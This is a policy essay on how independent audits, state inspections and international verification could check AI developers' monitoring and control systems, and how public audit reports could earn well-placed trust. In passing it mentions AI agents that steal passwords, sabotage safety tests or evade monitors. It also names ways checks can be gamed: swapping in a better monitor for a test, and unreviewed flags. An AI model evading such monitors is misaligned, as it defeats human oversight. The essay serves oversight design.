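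In late September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This is closer to an audit of an oversight system than anything in the state laws. However, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The accord adds no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies will meet to set the standards themselves.

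A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, says the government would license competing verifiers, judge both them and the developers by whether catastrophic risk was adequately mitigated, and revoke the licences of verifiers whose work proved deficient. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, the bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before that point. OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill was introduced on 23 July and was still before two House committees in early September, according to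 LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor examines | Who reads the full report | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Severe risks from a model before release | AI Office reads the developer's full model report, with available evaluators' reports | AI Office can investigate and fine under the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Compliance with the Act's framework rules; internal controls | Developer | Fines if the developer broke its framework |
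| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Risks, or controls needed to comply with state law | Developer | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit |
| White House Accord | Developer | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Developer and its board committee | The board committee sees that staff fix the problem |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably the developer, from licensed verifiers | Whether the developer adequately mitigates catastrophic risk | Possibly the government | Daily fines for violations; emergency orders in extreme cases |

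A separate House draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required audits twice a year and sent the results to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ArcaMax, though these details are tentative. Auditors would also have judged whether the developer's framework was adequate. That would close the main gap in the Illinois law, which lets a developer pass an audit by keeping weak promises.

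### Two places where audits were already compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

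*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer can decide that its tool falls outside the legal definition, for instance because a manager makes the final decision, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. The paper calls the absence of these documents "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether it is exempt or in breach.

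For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and tool vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Interviewees also said that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered themselves exempt.

The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. An official relying on the department's figures would have thought the law was working well.

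The EU's Digital Services Act requires each very large online platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can demand data and access to premises. It must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months. The European Commission receives the full report, and the public gets a version that may be redacted. If the report is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will fix the problems or why it won't.

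The first reports came out in late 2024. That they were produced at all was an improvement on New York. Auditors gave several large platforms negative opinions, even though the platforms had chosen and paid them. But the grades are crude because one negative finding makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails a single duty gets the same grade as one that fails ten. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on matters the Commission was already investigating, which were often the most serious ones.

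The audits have probably contributed little to enforcement so far. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025. It had opened the investigation that led to the fine two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit. Commission staff had their own powers to demand evidence, and the authorities in Illinois will need the same powers if a redacted report makes them suspicious.

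### Testing by governments

A government that doubts an auditor can run its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce, both test models before release. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI let the institute's staff read an internal safety monitor's reasoning, which ordinary customers could not see.

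Government testers may also know things that private auditors do not. An official with access to secret intelligence can judge whether a model's advice on weapons would work, and an expert from a signals intelligence agency can attack a monitor with unpublished techniques.

However, both institutes depend mainly on developers' cooperation. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, reprinted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), set up voluntary government access to new models. It encourages developers to give 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A government institute that relies on voluntary access has some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with developers.

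Governments also have their own interests. They buy AI systems, want their national companies to succeed, and change their priorities after elections. If they keep their methods secret, outsiders have to trust the government as well as the developer. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from ARI, a group that campaigns on AI policy, asked Trump in September to publish the still-confidential framework behind the June order.

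### Inspecting the auditors

Governments can also check the auditors' work. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects a selection of their audits, every year for the biggest firms and at least every three years for most others. It can fine or ban auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the board's rules and budget.

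Inspection matters because qualified auditors can still do poor work. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% the year before. Inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so these rates overstate the problem across the industry, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, AI auditors lack the settled standards and century of practice that financial auditors have, and are unlikely to do better without inspection.

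There is some evidence that inspections improve audits. For years, some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that were open to inspection with those that were not, and found that the first group was more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls and doubts about its survival. Other differences between the countries may explain part of this gap, but the result is consistent with the one in Gujarat.

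Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. They also recommend tiers of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities. Someone good at finding security holes may know little about measuring a human reviewer's miss rate. California's SB 813 begins to create such a system by requiring the state to write procedures for suspending a verifier that misrepresents its work, has a conflict of interest or suffers a security lapse.

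If six AI developers each had one audit a year, an AI inspectorate could examine every audit in detail, whereas the PCAOB can review only a small share of the thousands in its remit. But with so few auditors, punishing one would be difficult. Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four accounting firms big enough for most large multinational clients, and American officials became wary of losing another. If an AI inspectorate had to ban one of the two or three auditors able to examine an oversight system, the next developer might have nobody to hire.

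Inspectors' plans can also leak. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential PCAOB lists of audits due for inspection, partly through former PCAOB employees the firm had hired. KPMG then reviewed and improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams. An AI inspectorate would hire from the same small pool as auditors and developers, so it would need to keep its inspection plans secret from most of its own staff.

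### A second team that the state chooses

The Comptroller's review in New York in effect repeated an earlier test, and it found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance where the first had found one. Engineers also repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat. A government could require developers to let a second team repeat the tests, and could choose that team itself.

Because there are so few audits each year, the second team should repeat a random part of every audit rather than the whole of one audit in ten, chosen at random. One year it might count how many of the developer's sessions reach the monitor, and the next it might time a shutdown drill. The first auditor would know that the second team could check any of its findings, and the developer would not have to host two complete audits.

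The second team should finish before it sees the first team's answers. Otherwise it might check only what is in the first team's report, as Sheshadri and colleagues' AI investigators often did with summaries. Where possible, the second team should also avoid relying on the same logs as the first.

Illinois would find this hard under its current law. The state gets a redacted report, has no right to the auditor's working papers and cannot send in its own team. Amending the law to give it those powers would probably make the audits more credible than a larger fine would.

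### Cost, capture and slow standards

Critics say all this will cost too much. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that a 2025 version of the auditor register alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

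Audit fees are small for the biggest developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Illinois divides the cost of administering its Act among the large developers so that taxpayers don't pay it. The demand on engineers' time is a more serious burden, because the engineers who have to answer the auditors' questions are often the same people who maintain the monitor. That is a reason to limit compulsory audits to developers whose agents could do serious damage, and to accept one good audit in several jurisdictions. Illinois has made a start by allowing developers to comply through an equivalent federal law, if one is enacted.

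Capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a harder problem. Under the White House Accord, the companies themselves will meet to decide what good practice is. California's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Industry engineers know how the systems work, so excluding them would produce bad standards. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry, which could reveal capture but would not stop it.

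No known arrangement is immune to capture. But if a private firm does the audit, a government body inspects it and another team repeats part of it, a developer that wants a false result has to influence all three. This protection would be weaker if all three hired from the same few organisations.

The last objection is that standards do not exist yet. At a hearing on California's register, the state's Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to poor audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal. New York's experience partly supports this, since auditors there did not agree on what made an auditor legitimate. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has yet written them for AI oversight systems.

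Fathom replies that any fixed method would soon be out of date, so it prefers to set the outcome in law and let verifiers compete to find the best way to measure it. That would work if the government could quickly tell good verifiers from bad ones. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could look as good as a careful one for years, and developers would have reason to choose the cheaper and more lenient one. The government would need other ways to compare verifiers, such as giving each one the same system with planted faults.

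Some claims can also be audited before anyone agrees on general standards. An auditor with enough access and time can count the sessions that a monitor never received, without needing a theory of AI safety. A law could start with requirements for coverage, logs and response times, then add requirements for detection as methods improve.

### Convincing a rival state

Everything so far assumes that a government has power over the developer. An American audit of an American company will not reassure China, or the other way round, because each government would suspect the other of helping its own companies cheat.

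The PCAOB faced a small version of this problem. China refused for more than a decade to let it inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets. Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in because its companies wanted American investors' money. A state that gained nothing from an AI agreement would have no similar reason to open its data centres.

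The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the most developed system for checking on suspicious states. Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to build them and let the agency verify that they are not diverting nuclear material from power plants and laboratories. The agency starts with the harm it wants to prevent and works back to a goal that inspectors can measure, rather than trying to prove that nothing is missing.

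The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material a state would need to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. It bases its detection deadlines on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Separated plutonium would take weeks, so inspectors aim to detect a diversion within about a month. They have three months for spent reactor fuel, which needs more processing, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

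Inspectors also decide how likely they want to be to catch a diversion. For sensitive material the usual figure is 90%. Suppose a store holds N containers, a state would have to empty d of them to get a significant quantity, and β is the chance of missing the theft. The number of containers to check is about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

If 300 containers hold 2 kilograms of plutonium each, a state would have to empty four to get 8 kilograms. To keep the chance of missing the diversion (β) to 10%, inspectors have to check about 131 containers. If each container held only 200 grams, the state would have to empty 40, and inspectors would need to check only 17.

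Nuclear inspectors need access. Each state declares what material it has and where. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. The original agreements concentrated on declared material, and Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by running a secret weapons programme partly at a site that inspectors were visiting. A stronger, voluntary agreement now lets inspectors visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice. States may protect commercial secrets by covering equipment or steering inspectors around it, and they can reject individual inspectors.

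Inspectors can detect a false declaration without stopping a country from building a bomb, as happened in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated plutonium once, but inspectors' samples contained chemical traces of several separations. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and the agency referred the matter to the UN Security Council in 1993. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

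### Which parts carry over to software

The method of setting a goal by working back from the harm also applies easily to AI oversight. If an agent needs four minutes to send stolen passwords out of a network, a monitor has to raise the alarm in less than four minutes. No foreign inspector could respond that fast, so inspectors would have to verify the developer's automatic alarm instead of watching the agents directly.

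Sampling carries over less well, because one harmful session may be enough to cause a disaster. In the running example, an inspector who could recognise every harmful session on sight would need to read about 206,000 of the million to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one session were harmful, she would have to read 900,000 to have the same chance of finding it.

Accounting for material does not work at all for AI models, because copying a model's weights removes nothing, whereas stealing plutonium leaves the container lighter. The copy also fits on a few hard drives. Deleted software leaves no traces comparable to those in North Korea's nuclear waste, unless someone kept a log that the state could not alter.

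Inspectors can count computer chips, which makes them more like plutonium. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to explain each record with a training history that the inspectors could partly rerun. If a country had a million chips and used 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run, inspectors would need to check only about 230 chips, by the IAEA's formula, for a 90% chance of finding one used in the run. This works only if the records are hard to falsify and the country has declared all its chips.

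Such a system could verify a limit on training, but it would not show that a rival's oversight system works. To establish that, inspectors would have to examine monitors, permissions and logs, which would take Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level and is not yet feasible. Rivals would also have reasons to refuse, because a list of the monitor's weaknesses would help a foreign intelligence service attack the developer, and an inspector could plant something on the network.

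Weapons inspectors have worked on a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. The equipment took secret measurements but displayed only a green or red light. The three parties built prototypes but never put the equipment into use. The owner of the material feared that it would leak secrets, and the inspectors feared that the owner had rigged it to show green, so both had to be able to examine the equipment's design.

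Two rival states could test a monitor on a sealed computer that they build jointly. The inspecting state would load 300 planted sessions, and the computer would display only how many the monitor flagged. The inspecting state would not see the monitor, and the developer would not see the sessions. The developer could still cheat by bringing a better monitor to the test than the one it uses every day, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. To rule that out, inspectors would need tamper-evident records from the developer's own computers showing that the same monitor was running there before and after the test.

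## What makes audit results believable to the public

Most members of the public will see only a headline about an audit or, at best, a paragraph from its summary, and they have to judge from that whether to believe the developer. A rival government, by contrast, can send engineers to examine a sealed computer.

### Whom people say they trust

Most Americans do not want developers to be the only ones checking their AI. Close to nine in ten respondents supported outside checks in both Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Gallup asked who should do the testing, independent experts were the clear favourite (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked people to choose between compulsory and voluntary review, and *Ensuring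 the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked whom they would trust to run advanced AI.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Support or oppose review of the most powerful systems by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | 89% support |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Support or oppose making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
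| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Nationally representative sample of US adults | Who should test AI systems for safety before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters from an opt-in web panel, June 2026 | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | "who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems | "None of the above" was the most common answer |

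The percentages depend on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for preferring mandatory standards to no regulation.

Polls suggest that neither AI companies nor the government can count on public trust. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use. Fathom (2025) reports that 56% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI and 35% trust the federal government, though Fathom campaigns for independent verifiers and so has an interest in that result.

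Even so, most of the 1,277 people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Many people would probably accept having the government set the rules and independent experts do the tests.

### Why a preference is not a reaction

Verasight's question about independent evaluators offered four answers, two for and two against. In the same survey, Verasight asked about a real dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model, which is explained in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). The question was who should judge whether the model was safe. People could also answer that they were not familiar enough with the situation, and 56% did, while 30% trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic. Many people who want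 independent evaluation in principle may therefore have no opinion about any actual evaluator.

"Independent experts" are also easy to like because they are unnamed, with no known funders or record of mistakes. A real auditor might have used the developer's laptops and free computing credits. On a different subject, Verasight tested whether naming a sponsor changed support for a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 64% among people who read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it and 69% among those who read only that "a Senator" had. A gap that small could be partly or entirely due to chance, and naming an auditor could have quite a different effect.

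People who agree on a safeguard can also expect different things from it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question did not specify what kind. Some of them might be satisfied by a 35-second stop that depends on a manager's order, and others might not.

Surveys can get more considered answers by briefing people first. In 2025, the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults expert-reviewed arguments for and against several proposals before asking for their views. These answers may be better informed, but most readers of an audit will not have had a briefing.

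Another way is to make people choose between systems. In the experiment described in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), each pair of hiring systems differed in up to six ways, such as whether a human made the decision and whether an independent bias audit was available. This can show how much people value an audit compared with, say, a right to appeal. But the audit was either available or not, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice the difference between a careful audit and a careless one.

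### Trust that follows quality

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long been sceptical of polls about trust because, as she pointed out in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, people often keep relying on institutions they tell pollsters they distrust. She also rejects the popular aim of increasing trust, because trusting someone dishonest or incompetent is a mistake. She argues instead for well-placed trust, where people trust those who deserve it and no one else.

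On her account, people have to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable at a particular task. A reader might reasonably trust an auditor to count an AI developer's sessions, but not to predict how the developer's next model will behave.

An audit can increase public trust without helping readers judge which developers deserve it. Suppose 40% of readers trust a developer whose oversight system is sound, and 40% trust another whose system has serious flaws. If a certificate raises both figures to 60%, readers are no better at telling the two developers apart. A useful audit report might instead raise the first figure to 60% and lower the second to 20%.

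Certification labels can increase trust in AI systems, but that trust may not be deserved. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label increased their trust and their willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. But participants responded to described scenarios and could not check the systems' quality, so the study does not show whether their trust was deserved.

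Other studies found that labels had no effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites two of them, one by Kim and colleagues (2008), whose participants may not have understood or recognised the labels, and a 2024 study of AI certification labels. It also describes a possible tipping point, beyond which a system already seems trustworthy enough that a label adds nothing. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party, but that is another stated preference.

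*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large randomised experiment in which people trusted AI-written search answers more when the answers included links to sources, even if the links were wrong or invented. Footnotes in an audit report could have the same effect on readers who never check them. In the same experiment, highlighting the AI's confidence in its answer reduced trust, whether that confidence was high or low.

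Other evidence suggests that auditors lose little trust by admitting uncertainty, though the previous finding might tempt them to leave it out. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, in which they told some readers that a published figure was uncertain. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Saying vaguely that the true number might be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more. Readers who saw a range recognised that the figure was uncertain without dismissing it, which is close to what O'Neill wants.

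Disclosing faults can increase trust in the organisation that discloses them. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different messages about a COVID-19 vaccine. Openly describing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust. An auditor who reports a monitor's failures may therefore lead readers to trust the developer's system less and the auditor more, and both reactions would be appropriate.

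Disclosing a conflict of interest is less effective than it sounds. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Readers should know who paid an auditor, but knowing this doesn't enable them to correct for the auditor's bias. It is better to remove the conflict, as the Gujarat experiment did.

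### Audits that only comfort

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become "rituals of verification". He was writing mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors often checked whether an organisation had a system for checking its work, rather than examining the work itself. Organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted. The audits reassured people but gave them little information about the work, and when something went wrong, the usual response was to demand more audits.

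The Illinois law could easily lead to audits like this, because developers write their own frameworks. Staff required to read 50 flags a week who fell behind could meet the target by picking the easiest ones, and the auditor would find a perfect record.

Certification can reassure people without informing them, as some website privacy seals have done. Benjamin Edelman (2011) compared websites with and without the TRUSTe seal and found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe did little to verify the sites it certified, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal. The certificate from BBBOnline, a competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements, appeared to have some positive value.

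Restaurant inspections in Los Angeles County worked better. Starting in 1998, restaurants had to display a letter grade based on their latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores improved and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Revenue rose by nearly 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. The inspectors worked for the county, so restaurants did not choose them, and the grades distinguished clean kitchens from dirtier ones.

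Power's theory explains the seals and the labels that raised trust in imaginary systems, but not the labels that had no effect, since a ritual that nobody understands may not even comfort people. The Los Angeles case shows that a simple public grade can be informative if it depends on a real inspection. The experiments on vaccines and numerical uncertainty support O'Neill's approach. The conflict-of-interest experiment suggests that honest information may still not help people who don't know how to use it. O'Neill would probably agree, because she has argued that openness alone can overwhelm people with information they cannot assess.

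*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) adds that people must trust the auditors and that failing an audit must have meaningful consequences. A pass is also weak evidence if nearly every system gets one. Suppose half of all oversight systems are sound, and an auditor passes 95% of those. If the auditor also passes 80% of the unsound ones, a pass raises the chance that a system is sound from 50% to only 54%. If the auditor passes 20% of the unsound ones, a pass raises it to 83%.

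Auditors should publish how many clients have failed their audits. Because there are only a few AI developers to audit, that record will be short for years, so auditors should also publish how well they detect faults planted to test them.

One bad certificate might make the public trust all the others less. Participants in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels that identify AI-made images, trusted the labels less if some turned out to be wrong. If a developer suffered a serious breach a month after "passing" an audit, people would probably trust AI audits less too.

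### What a public report should contain

Published reports on AI models usually describe the tests but omit context that would help readers judge them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored the information in 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 as comprehensive (2), minimal (1) or missing (0) in each category. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers conflicts of interest and how a company chose and paid the evaluators.

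Only three of the 20 reports gave any details about integrity, mostly about people hired for comparison tests rather than the evaluators. None stated what would make its results out of date. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how carefully the evaluations were done.

To fill the gaps, Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", which can be a separate document or part of an existing report. It describes who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Auditors also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

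*What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance published by Canada's industry department (ISED), has a shorter minimum list of what evaluators should state: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings of the system, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right would have a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The minimum list does not include an expiry date, though an audit of a fast-changing oversight system needs one.

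Combining the two produces eight items that a member of the public should be able to find quickly.

| Item | Example for the hypothetical developer | What a reader might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The monitor flags stolen passwords and sabotaged safety tests | The AI is safe |
| Scope | One model, one version of the monitor, three weeks in September | The result covers every model and tool |
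| Access | Logs, code and billing records, but no private interviews with staff | The auditor saw everything |
| Who chose and paid | The developer did both | The auditor had nothing to lose |
| What the developer withheld | Two passages about blind spots | The report is complete |
| Findings | Catches and misses for each kind of harm, with ranges | The monitor missed nothing |
| What would change the conclusion | A better result on sabotage, or the discovery of another unmonitored tool | The matter is settled |
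| Expiry | A date, or the next change of model or monitor | Last year's result applies to today's system |

A developer could still fill in every row with false information. Staufer and colleagues accept that disclosures are hard to verify and that writing them takes time away from testing. Repeat tests by a second team would help with verification, but they are rare even for ordinary benchmarks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for *Evaluation Cards* and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

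Some details should stay private, including the planted cases and the monitor's blind spots. ISED recommends giving three audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments could see more sensitive material, and the developer would get full details of the weaknesses so it could fix them.

Readers of the public version also need different things from it. Ten experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that auditors currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, partly because the reports assume technical knowledge. Reuel and colleagues built separate views of the same results for researchers and policy readers. An auditor could similarly open the report with a short summary that links each sentence to its evidence.

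### A summary for the running example

Suppose an auditor plants 150 password thefts and 150 acts of sabotage among the hypothetical developer's million monthly sessions. A summary of about 120 words could cover all eight items:

> We tested whether the company's monitor flags agents that steal passwords or sabotage safety tests. It flagged 148 of 150 planted thefts but only 120 of 150 acts of sabotage (80%; likely range 73–86%). The monitor did not receive 3% of sessions, and staff read one flag in seven. We cannot conclude that the company would stop most harmful sessions. Full coverage, better sabotage detection and review of every flag would change our view. We did not test agents that try to evade the monitor. We spent three weeks on site with logs, code and billing records. The company chose and paid us, and removed two passages about blind spots. These results expire on 31 March 2027,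 or when the company changes its model or monitor.

The same audit could also be summarized in one word, "passed". That would be accurate if the developer and the auditor had set the pass mark at 85%, since the monitor flagged 268 of the 300 planted sessions, or 89%. But a reader would not learn that the monitor missed a fifth of the sabotage, that it never received about 30,000 sessions a month, or that staff left most flags unread.

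The longer summary will probably make fewer people trust the developer, which is the right result in this case. It might still fail if readers skip the numbers or don't understand them, so the auditor should test it on readers before publication. One group could see the summary above, and another could see a version in which the monitor received every session, caught nearly all the sabotage and had every flag reviewed.

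If 60% of readers trusted the developer with the better system and 40% trusted the developer with the worse one, about 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If both groups trusted the developer equally, the auditor would need to rewrite the summary. A summary that said only "Passed" would fail this test, because both groups would read the same word.
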